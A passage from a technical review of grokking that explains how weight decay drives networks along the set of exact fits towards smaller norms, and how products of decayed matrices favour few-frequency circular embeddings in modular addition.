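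The loss grows with the square of the distance from the zero-loss set, so the main part of the gradient is perpendicular to the set and proportional to the distance. Along the set, the loss stays at zero and has no curvature, so the part of the gradient parallel to the set is at most proportional to the square of the distance.

Weight decay keeps the network slightly off the set, at a distance proportional to the penalty strength λ′, where the loss gradient balances the decay's pull away from the set. At that distance, the loss pushes the network along the set with a force of order λ′², while the decay pushes it along the set with a force of order λ′. If the decay is weak enough, it alone determines the drift.

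The network then moves in the direction that reduces the norm fastest while still fitting the training examples exactly. This is a stronger claim than that the norm falls. Musat shows this movement in a model with three weights that learns from the example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. From each of four starting points, the model moved first to the plane of weights that fit this example exactly, then straight to (1, 1, 1).

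### Two proofs and their assumptions

Musat's theorems concern networks trained on squared error, with at least as many weights as training outputs to fit. They assume that the network is smooth and fits the training data exactly at the start, that decay is vanishingly weak, and that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The network stays near the zero-loss set because gradient flow never increases the sum of loss and penalty. Since the loss starts at zero, it can never exceed the initial penalty, which can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough λ′.

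The result about the gradient's direction also requires a set without corners or crossings. Musat proved that this condition holds for almost every choice of training targets. But the targets of modular addition are one very regular choice, so the theorem does not guarantee it for them.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, start from random weights instead of an exact fit. They also study gradient flow with vanishing decay. Their loss must be smooth, the path without decay must stay bounded, and the set on which it ends must be a smooth surface with the loss curving upwards at some minimum rate on either side. They proved that training then has two phases:

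- **A fast phase.** Over any fixed length of time, the path with decay approaches the path without decay as λ′ goes to zero. The network arrives close to the exact fit it would have reached anyway.
- **A slow phase.** On a timescale of 1/λ′, the network drifts along the set, following the steepest decrease of the norm.

The order of the limits matters because the network stays at its first exact fit without decay, however long training lasts, but eventually leaves it with any positive decay, however weak. It then drifts along the set of exact fits until no small movement within the set reduces the norm. If the set is curved, this endpoint could be only a local minimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the smallest norm of all exact fits.

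The proof also does not guarantee better answers on unseen examples, as Boursier and colleagues point out. They rely on the common observation that smaller weights generalise better, and their examples fit it. In one, they filled in a 20 × 20 matrix from half its entries, using the product of two factor matrices and a weight decay of 0.001. The true matrix had three non-zero singular values. The training error fell quickly to zero, but all the singular values of the product were large. Much later, all but three decayed towards zero, and the product gave the correct missing entries. Small factors favour a low-rank product, which has few non-zero singular values. The proof covers the drift towards such a matrix but does not show that training reaches it, because low-rank solutions are among the degenerate points the proof has to exclude.

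Whether a model generalises can depend on which norm training minimises. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, studied linear regression with far more features than examples, where only a few features matter. They built a family of norms that differ in how strongly they favour solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Minimising any of these norms fits the noiseless training data exactly, but the solution recovers the true coefficients only on one side of a threshold. On the other side, its error is as large as if every coefficient had been set to zero. To explain generalisation by norm minimisation, one must therefore also explain why the true rule is small in the norm being minimised.

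### The embedding on its own

For modular addition, Musat tested whether norm minimisation alone can produce circles. The network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and p = 37, and its first weight matrix E served as the embedding matrix. Instead of training the network, Musat simulated the movement of E while always giving the output matrix W its best value, meaning the smallest W that fits every training pair exactly. Such a W exists because the hidden units outnumber the training pairs. The embeddings then move so as to reduce

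$$\|E\|^2 + \|W(E)\|^2.$$

An embedding matrix can lower this cost by shrinking or by making the training pairs easier to fit with small output weights.

In five runs from random embeddings, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. Training loss was zero throughout, so residual error, the driver of feature change in some accounts, played no part. In the one run for which Musat describes the final embeddings, each frequency had cosine and sine parts of equal size at right angles, so the symbols lay on true circles. Different circles lay in perpendicular planes and used different hidden units.

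Musat's simulation is evidence that norm minimisation makes the layout regular, but it does not show that the embeddings use few dimensions, because Musat does not count how many frequencies survived. The embeddings may well use many dimensions, since McCracken and colleagues found that perceptrons with one hidden layer and no separate embedding matrix kept all the available frequencies.

The simulation also assumes that the output layer adjusts instantly. Musat checked the broader theory in ordinary training, using five networks with p = 11, 128 hidden units, a learning rate of 1 and a decay of 0.0001. At each stage, Musat compared the actual change in the weights with the direction along the zero-loss set that reduces the norm fastest. The two agreed best while test loss was falling, as the theory predicts. The test set contained only seven pairs, so the timing of generalisation is rather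 uncertain, but the comparison of directions does not depend on the test set.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that minimising the weight decay term is not enough for grokking. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer, it only makes the embeddings uniform, so that those of consecutive numbers lie close together. The choice of training pairs then determines whether the network answers unseen pairs correctly. They report that a deliberately chosen training set can keep test accuracy below 100%.

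The point about the training set is sound and fits the geometric account. The training pairs determine which weights reach zero loss, so a different selection of pairs can change which of those weights are smallest. Without any pairs to fit, weight decay would drive every weight to zero. The paper's measure of uniformity, the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers, is less convincing because it also falls when the whole embedding matrix shrinks without changing its layout.

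### Cross-entropy, Adam and large steps

Most transformers in this field differ from the networks in these theorems in at least two ways: they use cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so no finite weights give zero loss. Without weight decay the weights grow without limit, which breaks an assumption of Boursier and colleagues, who describe the zero-loss set as lying "at infinity". Musat's proofs do not cover cross-entropy either. With weight decay the growth stops, because the gradient shrinks as the margins widen until the pull of the decay balances it. The drift towards smaller weights may then look much the same, but fits with wide margins still have lower loss, which can influence which fit the network reaches.

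This continuing pressure is one way late generalisation can happen without weight decay, as in the division experiment of Power and colleagues. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, regression tasks show grokking only with weight decay. Gromov's work on modular arithmetic appears to be a counterexample, since Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) note in *To Grok Grokking* that Gromov's two-layer networks grokked without any regularisation, and Kim describes the same design as using squared loss. Norm minimisation is therefore not the only route to late generalisation.

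Adam causes a different difficulty because it changes the direction of the loss step. Suppose a linear model has a single training input, (1, 3). The gradient points along (1, 3), at right angles to the line of exact fits. Adam's rescaling turns the step towards (1, 1), which meets the line at 63°. Each time weight decay pulls the model off the line, the correction also moves it along the line. Under AdamW, a network may therefore take a different path and stop at a fit other than the one with the smallest norm.

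Large steps matter less, provided they stay below a limit. For plain gradient descent on a linear model with learning rate α, Kim's analysis gives the condition α(h + λ′) < 2, where h is the largest curvature of the loss. Above this limit, the weights swing across the zero-loss set with growing amplitude. Just below it, they still overshoot, but the swings die out. The swings have no effect on the drift if the zero-loss set is flat, but they can add to it if the set is curved. Musat had to average the weight changes over ten steps to remove such oscillations. Training on random batches adds a further drift, but experiments that use every pair at each step avoid it.

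The account also fails when decay is strong, because the loss can no longer keep the network close to an exact fit. This may explain why some networks in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* fitted their training pairs and later stopped fitting them.

### The timescale in linear models

The slow timescale has a simple derivation in a linear model with fixed features. The model's output is $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where the features φ(x) never change and training adjusts only θ. The gradient of the squared loss is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. Let b be a direction perpendicular to all of them. The loss never changes the component of θ along b, and each step of gradient descent with weight decay multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ = αλ′ is the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights. After k steps the component has fallen to

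$$(1-\lambda)^k \approx e^{-\lambda k}$$

of its original size. Shrinking it to a fraction ε takes about ln(1/ε)/λ steps. At the usual AdamW settings, where λ is 0.001, a component that the loss does not support halves in about 700 steps and falls to a tenth in 2,300.

Kim divides these unsupported directions into those that affect no answers and those that affect only the answers to unseen inputs, as u does in Musat's two-weight model. All the slow improvement comes from the second kind. In a synthetic model with 60 weights, 8 directions affected the training answers, 12 affected only unseen ones and 40 affected nothing. When Kim enlarged or reduced the part of the weights in the 12 directions during training, the training answers did not change, but the delay shifted as the formula predicts, by about 1,100 steps for a tenfold enlargement.

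The rate depends on whether the decay is applied directly to the weights or added to the loss as a penalty. If it is added to the loss and the optimiser uses momentum β, the momentum accumulates the penalty's gradient, and the rate rises from λ to about λ/(1−β). With β = 0.95, Kim measured a rate about 21 times that of direct decay at the same settings.

Xu and colleagues proved that a fixed-feature model can fit the training data early, continue to do badly on unseen data, and finally generalise. Weakening the decay can make the delay before generalisation arbitrarily long. Boursier and colleagues had not proved that the first fit generalises badly or that the later one generalises well.

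### The timescale in trained networks

If weight decay also determines the timescale in networks, the delay should be a moderate multiple of 1/λ, or of (1−β)/λ where momentum accumulates the decay. The table lists several delays in these units. The accuracy thresholds used to measure them differ, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Experiment | Unit in steps | Generalisation at step | In units |
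|---|---|---|---|
| Musat, simulated embedding, p = 37 | 1,000 | about 2,000 | 2 |
| Kim, perceptron, p = 17 | 1,667 | about 10,500 | 6.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues, transformer, p = 113 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 10 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, 29 transformers, p = 97 | 1,000 | 6,500 to 21,000 | 6.5 to 21 |

The unit gives the right order of magnitude for the onset but does not determine it. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all had the same weight decay and learning rate, yet their onsets differed by a factor of three. Even by the earliest onset, a component that the loss did not support would have shrunk to 0.15% of its original size. The delay must therefore involve weights that the loss was still supporting, presumably because the memorised answers depended on them until another solution could replace them.

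Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the remaining variation. They argue that the delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2},$$

where the two norms are those at memorisation and after generalisation. Across 293 runs on three kinds of task, the delay varied inversely with both weight decay and learning rate, and it correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the norm ratio. A method based on the formula predicted the delay at the time of memorisation with an average error of 35%.

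These results suggest that the timescale holds under AdamW, which the proofs for gradient flow do not cover. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism. The derivation treats the network as linear near an exact fit, and the condition it gives as sufficient for this requires a width far above 2,000, whereas the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues also measured a contraction rate of 0.00141 per step where λ was 0.001. If this is the rate for the squared norm, which appears in their formula, weight decay alone would give 0.002, so the loss was offsetting part of the shrinkage.

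The weights must change direction, as well as shrink, to explain the change in answers. In a ReLU network without constant terms, shrinking all the weights evenly multiplies every score by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) predicts the delay with a formula that requires the squared norm to fall below a threshold and the weights to turn through a certain angle, about 48° for p = 97. The formula's average error was 17.7% on 26 runs not used for calibration, whose delays varied by a factor of 41.

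The change of direction could come from new features or from a different use of old ones. Kim's perceptron shows that timing cannot distinguish the two. Judged by timing alone, the network behaved like a linear model with fixed features. Across 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum, the runs that reached 90% test accuracy took a time almost exactly proportional to the unit from the linear theory. Late in training, the test loss also fell at a rate within 25% of the prediction.

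Kim then fixed the set of unsupported directions at step 2,000 and tracked the component of the weights along them. This component would have shrunk at the predicted rate in a linear model, but in the perceptron it shrank several times more slowly because the directions had rotated as the network's features changed. The result comes from one random initialisation, but it shows that a network can follow the linear timescale while learning new features.

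## Why small weights can mean few dimensions and even spacing

Weight decay lowers a matrix's effective rank only if it shrinks some directions more than others. This can happen when a network multiplies weight matrices together, because each direction of the product then requires weight in each of those matrices.

### The cost of a product

Suppose a network represents the weight w = 4 as a product ab. The weight decay penalty, half the sum of the squares of a and b, is 8.5 when a = 4 and b = 1, but 4 when a = b = 2, which is the minimum. In general, the minimum penalty for a product equal to w is |w|, whereas the penalty for a single weight w is ½w². The slope of ½w² shrinks to zero as w does, so a weight that is even slightly useful stays nonzero. The slope of |w| stays the same size as w shrinks, so the penalty can push such a weight to exactly zero.

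The same holds for each direction of a matrix. If W = AB, then

$$\min_{AB=W}\ \tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big)=\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the singular values of W, which mathematicians call its nuclear norm. To reach the minimum, write W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular and of length 1. Then share each direction equally between the factors by setting A = UΣ^{1/2} and B = Σ^{1/2}Vᵀ. No other factors do better, because

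$$\sum_i\sigma_i=\operatorname{tr}(U^\top A\,B\,V)\le\|A\|\,\|B\|\le\tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big).$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative.

Two matrices that differ only in one sign illustrate the effect:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Matrix | Singular values | Cost as a single matrix | Least cost as a product |
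|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| W₂ | 1.41, 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |

W₁ is a column of ones times a row of ones, each with a squared norm of 2. W₂ has rank 2, and the smallest factors that produce it each have a squared norm of about 2.83. Weight decay on the whole matrix penalises W₁ and W₂ equally, but weight decay on the factors penalises W₁ less.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, derive the effect for a linear network that has to match a target matrix. If the network is a product of two matrices penalized with strength λ′, each singular value s of the target becomes s − λ′, or zero if s is no larger than λ′. If it is a single matrix with the same penalty, s becomes s/(1+λ′). For a target with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ′ = 0.4, the product keeps three directions, with singular values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while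 the single matrix keeps all five.

Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that the link does not depend on the particular loss. At every local minimum of the penalised loss, the factors are balanced, meaning AᵀA = BBᵀ, and the penalty on them equals the nuclear norm of their product. Under gradient flow, the loss changes both sides of this equation equally, and weight decay shrinks the difference between them exponentially. At a decay of 0.001 per step, the difference would fall to 14% of its starting value within 1,000 steps, well before a typical onset. The proof does not cover AdamW, but in a small transformer trained with AdamW, the factors still approached balance, and faster under stronger decay. Kobayashi and colleagues use the result to explain low-rank attention in language models.

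The identity applies only to matrices that the network multiplies directly, such as the last two in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. A non-linear function between the matrices breaks it. A small nuclear norm also does not guarantee the fewest possible directions. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Parrilo, 2007) gives a condition under which minimising the nuclear norm finds the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations. Random equations meet this condition with high probability if there are enough of them, but the training pairs of modular addition are far from random equations.

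### The circle and the simplex

Networks that sort images into K classes often spread the classes over many dimensions instead of compressing them into a few. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrangement these networks reach late in training, called neural collapse. All examples of a class share one internal vector, which points the same way as the output weights for that class. Measured from their common centre, the K class vectors form a simplex, which means they have equal lengths and every two of them have a cosine of −1/(K−1). Three classes make an equilateral triangle and four make a regular tetrahedron. A simplex of K classes takes K−1 dimensions, so 97 classes would take 96.

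Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, ask why networks trained on modular addition form circles instead. They compare two possible sets of output weights, each with one vector of length 1 per answer. One set lies evenly spaced on a single circle, and the other forms a simplex. For K = 97:

| | Circle | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2 | 96 |
| Singular values | two of 6.96 | 96 of 1.005 |
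| Weight norm | 9.85 | 9.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 13.9 | 96.5 |

Both matrices have the same weight norm because each consists of 97 vectors of length 1, so weight decay on the output matrix alone would penalize them equally. Tan and colleagues assume that the output matrix is a product of two matrices that are both subject to weight decay, which makes the penalty depend on the output matrix's nuclear norm.

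The simplex separates the answers better. Tan and colleagues calculate by how much, assuming that the internal vector for each answer matches its output vector. As K grows, the circle's cross-entropy exceeds the simplex's by an amount that approaches

$$\log\Big(\frac1{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}e^{\cos\theta/\tau}\,d\theta\Big),$$

where τ is the temperature, a number by which the network divides its scores before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 1 the gap is log 1.266, or 0.236. The circle's nuclear norm is smaller by 82.6, so its total cost is lower once the penalty strength exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003. The gap in cross-entropy stays bounded as K grows while the saving in the penalty grows in proportion to K, so this critical strength falls roughly as 1/K.

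### Testing the comparison

At temperature 1, neither arrangement fits the data well. The circle's cross-entropy is 3.81 and the simplex's is 3.58, compared with 4.57 for random guessing. The circle assigns the correct answer a probability of only 2.2%, and the simplex 2.8%. A trained network does far better, but it has to scale up its scores to do so.

The circle then loses its advantage. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next, a single circle needs a factor of about 2,200, while the simplex needs 4.6. If the output matrix supplies this factor, its nuclear norm is about 30,600 for the circle and 440 for the simplex.

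The calculation uses only the number of classes, so the same figures would apply if the task were to classify 97 kinds of animal rather than to add numbers.

The result also depends on which matrices carry a penalty. Zhu and colleagues use the same nuclear-norm identity but arrive at the simplex. In their model, the matrix of scores is the product of the output weights and the internal vectors, which training can place anywhere. If each right answer scores 1, the nuclear norm of this matrix is 97 for both the circle and the simplex. The penalty is then the same for both, but cross-entropy is lower for the simplex. Zhu and colleagues proved that the simplex is the only global minimum of this model when the internal vectors have at least K dimensions.

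A third factor changes the outcome. If the score matrix is a product of N matrices that all decay, the least cost is

$$\frac N2\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}.$$

As N grows, the power 2/N approaches zero and the sum approaches a plain count of the directions. When all 48 frequencies for p = 97 are equally strong, the answers are equally far apart and form a simplex. Arrangements with a few circles, like those in trained transformers, are also candidates and lie between the simplex and the single circle. The table gives the weight penalty for several well-spread examples, each scaled so that the right answer is 100 times as probable as the next most probable one.

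| Frequencies | Dimensions | Cost with two factors | Cost with three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 213,000 | 6,740 |
| 1, 10 | 4 | 4,400 | 640 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 6 | 1,700 | 390 |
| 1, 22, 33, 47 | 8 | 930 | 290 |
| 1, 6, 16, 22, 35, 36 | 12 | 800 | 300 |
| all 48 (simplex) | 96 | 440 | 400 |

Using every frequency gives the lowest weight penalty with two factors, but a handful gives the lowest with three. The single circle has by far the highest penalty in both columns. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers for the same p relied mainly on about four frequencies. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores non-linear functions and assumes the network can place its internal vectors freely. But the calculation explains how weight decay can favour few frequencies without favouring only one.

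Two papers on neural collapse support the role of depth. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, studied networks with ReLU layers and squared error, again with internal vectors that training can place freely. For three layers and at least ten classes, or four layers and at least six, they constructed solutions with lower regularized loss than the collapsed one. Their number of dimensions grows only as the square root of the number of classes. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, obtained a similar result for cross-entropy and linear layers, where two layers and six classes suffice. They also proved that in very deep versions with weak enough decay, all but two directions of the best solution become negligible, because vectors arranged on a circle can separate any number of classes.

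These effects also appear in image classifiers, whose classes have no cyclic order. Garrod and Keating trained networks ending in three linear layers on two image datasets with ten classes each. Only four singular values of the output remained above one millionth on one dataset and three on the other, whereas a simplex would have nine.

Training does not always find the arrangement with the lowest penalty. Garrod and Keating found that with weak decay, some simplex solutions have no downhill direction to second order, so gradient descent can settle there. In wide networks, the simplex also corresponds to a larger family of weight settings than any arrangement of lower rank. Súkeník and colleagues found that stronger decay, larger learning rates and narrower layers led to fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the path of training as well as on the penalty.

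### Even spacing in a plane

Tan and colleagues argue that if the output vectors lie in a plane and have equal lengths, even spacing gives the lowest cross-entropy. A wrong answer at angle θ from the right one interferes by an amount $e^{(\cos\theta-1)/\tau}$, which decays exponentially with the squared distance between their two vectors. Classical results on points on a circle show that even spacing minimises the total for interference of this form. Moving one answer towards a neighbour therefore adds more interference than it removes.

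For example, when four answers are at the corners of a square and the temperature is 1, each receives a total interference of 0.871 from the other three. If the answer at 0° moves to 10°, its total rises to 0.884, the total for the answer at 90° rises to 0.941, and the total for the answer at 270° falls to 0.812. The average loss rises from 0.627 to 0.630.

Tan and colleagues' proof has a gap because it relies on an inequality that holds only for answers whose interference rises, and here the interference at 270° falls. The gap matters little for a network that fits well, because its loss almost equals the sum of the interference totals, which even spacing minimises.

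The order of the answers has to come from the addition itself, because evenly spaced output vectors would do equally well in any order. To explain the order, Tan and colleagues assume that the internal vector is the sum of the two embeddings. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them. If answer c sits at the angle 2πc/p, symbol a should sit at 4πa/p, so that the halfway angle for a and b is 2π(a+b)/p. They prove, using Fourier analysis, that only layouts with a single frequency achieve this for every pair.

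But two opposite directions are both halfway between a pair of embeddings. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the embeddings sit at 309° and 154°, and their sum points to 231°. The right answer, 1, sits at 51°, exactly opposite, so it receives the lowest possible score. At p = 97, this happens for about half of all pairs. Tan and colleagues assume the problem does not arise, but a real network has to solve it, as the pizza algorithm does by taking absolute values. Their argument explains why a single frequency suits the labels, but their linear model cannot perform modular addition.

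### Which layer organises first

Tan and colleagues propose that the output weights form their circle first and the embeddings follow. The loss pushes an internal vector only along combinations of the output vectors. If those lie in a plane, the loss moves the internal vectors only within that plane, and the embeddings only within a corresponding plane. The loss doesn't change the part of an embedding outside this corresponding plane, so weight decay shrinks that part exponentially.

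This mechanism is sound, and it would work equally well for several planes. However, it assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane and does not explain how they got there. The mechanism also works in reverse. The loss moves each output vector only along combinations of the internal vectors, so if the internal vectors settled in a plane first, the output weights would end up in that plane too.

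The argument that the output weights become low-dimensional first therefore depends on their learning faster than the embeddings. Every training pair updates all 97 output vectors but at most two of the 97 embeddings, so the embeddings receive sparser updates. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies of training to support this order. Measuring the effective rank of both matrices throughout training would test the order directly.

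### Embeddings as particles

Before the work on norm minimisation, Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied how a regular layout forms when the number of embedding dimensions is fixed at two. The task was addition modulo 17. The network added the two embeddings and passed the sum through 32 ReLU units. Muşat trained it 100 times at each of four strengths of weight decay, on 80% of the 153 unordered pairs.

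The symbols' embeddings formed either circles or evenly spaced grids. In a perfect grid, adding the two embeddings in each pair gives nearby points for all pairs with the same answer. Muşat counted a pair as an imperfection if the sum nearest to its own came from a pair with a different answer.

| Weight decay | Circles in 100 runs | Accuracy on unseen pairs, circles | Accuracy on unseen pairs, others | Average imperfections, others |
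|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 18.2% | 102 |
| Weakest | 1 | 77.4% | 34.8% | 73 |
| Middle | 12 | 65.9% | 51.6% | 40 |
| Strongest | 18 | 60.4% | 46.7% | 32 |

Stronger decay made the layouts more regular, but most were still not circles, so having only two dimensions does not guarantee a circle. Tan and colleagues derive a circle by also assuming that all embeddings have equal lengths, which is not true of grids. The circles that did form generalised imperfectly, perhaps because a single circle gives weak scores to symbols on nearly opposite sides, and a second circle that could compensate would need more than two dimensions.

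Muşat explains the layouts by two forces between the sums of pairs. The first, clustering, pulls together sums with the same answer and pushes apart sums with different answers. The push is stronger the closer the sums are, because the network has to fit a boundary between them. The second, alignment, pushes sums with the same answer outwards from the centre along a common line, which produces the wedge-shaped regions of the pizza algorithm.

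Muşat tested whether these forces are enough by simulating 17 particles that moved under them alone. With all forces at equal strength, 17 of 100 simulations ended in circles, close to the 18 in the network under the strongest decay. Halving the alignment force gave no circles, and doubling it gave 56. The match supports the description, although Muşat argues for the formulas informally rather than deriving them from the loss.

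In this account, weight decay acts on the embeddings through the later layers. Small weights in those layers keep the boundaries between answers wide, so the clustering force acts over long distances. Without decay, the boundaries can become so narrow that distant sums hardly affect each other, and the embeddings get stuck. Decay also keeps the constant terms of the ReLU units small, so each unit switches on close to the centre. This gives the sums a common point to align from.

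The particles in Muşat's simulation formed a regular arrangement without any change in their overall spread or number of dimensions. Muşat rescaled them at every step to keep the spread constant, and they moved in two dimensions throughout.

### When the best network uses every frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived regular waves from a penalty that does not favour few dimensions. They studied a one-hidden-layer network whose neurons square their input, trained on the whole addition table. As the penalty approaches zero, the best weights have the largest margin for their size.

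For a neuron with incoming weights u and v and outgoing weights w, the average margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\ne0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where the hats denote the strength and phase of each frequency j. Each term multiplies three strengths, so a neuron of fixed size does best to concentrate on one frequency. If it splits its squared weights equally between two, each product falls to 35% of its former value, and together they reach only 71%.

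Morwani and colleagues proved that in a network with at least 4(p−1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution has exactly one frequency per neuron and uses all (p−1)/2 frequencies across the network. For p = 97, that means 48 frequencies, which span 96 dimensions. All frequencies are necessary because the largest margin requires every wrong answer to score equally, as in a simplex. Other weights can solve the task without forming clean waves, but with smaller margins.

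The result depends on how the penalty measures size. Morwani and colleagues cubed the length of each neuron's weight vector and summed over the neurons. Doubling all of a squaring neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight. Two neurons that each produce half the output therefore have the same total penalty as one neuron that produces all of it, so this penalty does not favour using fewer neurons. Ordinary weight decay uses squared lengths, which would make the penalty 26% larger for the two neurons than for the one. It therefore favours fewer squaring neurons, and the theorem does not rule out that it would favour fewer frequencies too.

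*Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes how ordinary weight decay thins out neurons early in training. If a neuron's three strengths at some frequency have the same size x, they change at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda' x,$$

where C is a constant set by the task. The strengths grow only if x starts above λ′/C. In the paper's experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had a strongly dominant frequency. But a frequency disappears from the network only if none of its neurons survives, so a network can lose most of its neurons and keep all its frequencies.

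### What determines the number of frequencies

Unlike a squaring neuron's output, a ReLU neuron's output grows at the same rate as the sum of its squared weights. Doubling its incoming and outgoing weights multiplies both by four. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, ordinary weight decay is therefore the neutral penalty, which does not favor using few neurons. This fits He and colleagues' finding that such a network used every frequency. Morwani and colleagues trained similar ReLU networks on addition modulo 71, and each neuron's strongest frequency typically held about 90% of that neuron's power.

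A separate embedding matrix adds a third factor. Doubling all the weights then multiplies the scores by eight but the penalty by only four, so concentrating the scores in fewer directions lowers the penalty, as the three-factor column of the table above shows. A second hidden layer has a similar effect. This could explain why most frequencies disappeared when McCracken and colleagues added either one. The explanation is tentative because the identity for products does not hold exactly across ReLU layers, and nobody has tested it by varying the decay on each matrix separately.

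Learning an embedding with few dimensions thus seems to require at least three decayed factors between the symbols and the scores, decay strong enough to matter, and training that reaches the arrangement with the lower weight penalty. A regular layout requires much less, since margin maximisation produces clean waves at every frequency, and Muşat's particles form circles and grids at a constant size.

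## The view that shrinking the weights brings generalisation

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights while the network keeps fitting its training examples, as Musat proved for vanishingly weak decay. This shrinking explains grokking only if networks with smaller weights also do better on unseen examples. Researchers have argued for this in two ways. One argument concerns the norm of the whole network, and the other compares the norm needed to produce the same scores with memorised answers and with a general rule.

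### The L and the U

Liu and colleagues minimised the training loss at a series of fixed weight norms and measured the test loss at each one. Very small weights cannot produce the scores needed to fit the training examples, so both losses are high. As the norm grows, the training loss drops and stays low, forming an L-shaped curve. The test loss also drops but rises again at larger norms, forming a U-shaped curve. They call the intermediate range of norms the Goldilocks zone, where a network can both fit its training examples and generalise to unseen ones.

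A network that starts above this range can fit its training examples without shrinking, so it memorises them near its starting norm. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm. If the loss gradient does not counteract this decay, the norm shrinks exponentially, following the earlier formula, and takes about $\ln(w_0/w_c)/\lambda$ steps to fall from its starting value $w_0$ to the upper edge of the range at $w_c$. A network that starts inside the range should generalise without this delay.

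On this account, networks trained on images usually improve on training and test examples together because their initial weights are small enough. Liu and colleagues tested this by scaling up the initial weights by a constant factor and training with weak weight decay. A network trained this way on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset fitted them early but improved on unseen digits much later. The same change also produced a delay when networks classified film reviews as positive or negative and when they predicted a chemical property of molecules. For modular addition, Liu and colleagues nearly removed the delay by holding a transformer's weight norm at a small value.

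These experiments show that large initial weights can cause late generalisation on tasks unrelated to circles. They are weaker evidence about modular addition, where the delay appears with ordinary initial weights and is much more dramatic. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the embeddings, because a network with well-ordered embeddings can fit arithmetic data with a smaller norm than one with disordered embeddings. Multiplying the initial weights also makes the network's internal features change less during training, so the delay could come from slow feature learning instead of the norm itself.

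The account also predicts that too much decay is harmful, because it shrinks the weights below the good range. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports this pattern for networks with only 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10. The share that generalised was 20% without decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. This rise and fall matches the prediction, although some of the networks generalised without decay.

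### Score per unit of norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, divide the network into circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into scores. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the scores it produces for a given weight norm. Cross-entropy pushes the scores up, while weight decay shrinks the weights. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can reduce the weight penalty without lowering the scores by shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. If the more efficient circuit also implements the general rule, this shift raises test accuracy.

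A toy model illustrates the argument. It contains two fixed lookup tables that agree on every training example. On unseen examples, one table is right and the other is confidently wrong. Training changes only the strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$ of the general and the memorising table. A table of strength w has norm $Pw^{1/\kappa}$, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ stands for the depth of the network. (In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by $c^\kappa$.)

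In the main simulation, P was 1 for the general table and 2 for the memorising table, and κ was 1.2. Assuming that the squared norms add up, the cheapest way to reach a given total score is to minimise

$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}$$

with $w_G+w_M$ held fixed. The solution is

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M}=\Big(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\Big)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}=2^3=8.$$

The general table ends up eight times as strong as the other, which is enough to give the right answer on unseen examples. If κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest weight penalty drops the less efficient table.

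For generalisation to be delayed, the general table must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues arranged this by making each strength a product of two numbers. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows growth. The memorising table grew first. The general table began to grow significantly only around step 2,500, and then replaced the memorising table. The test loss fell together with the training loss when both tables could grow equally fast, and never fell when the general table was the less efficient one.

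### The critical number of examples

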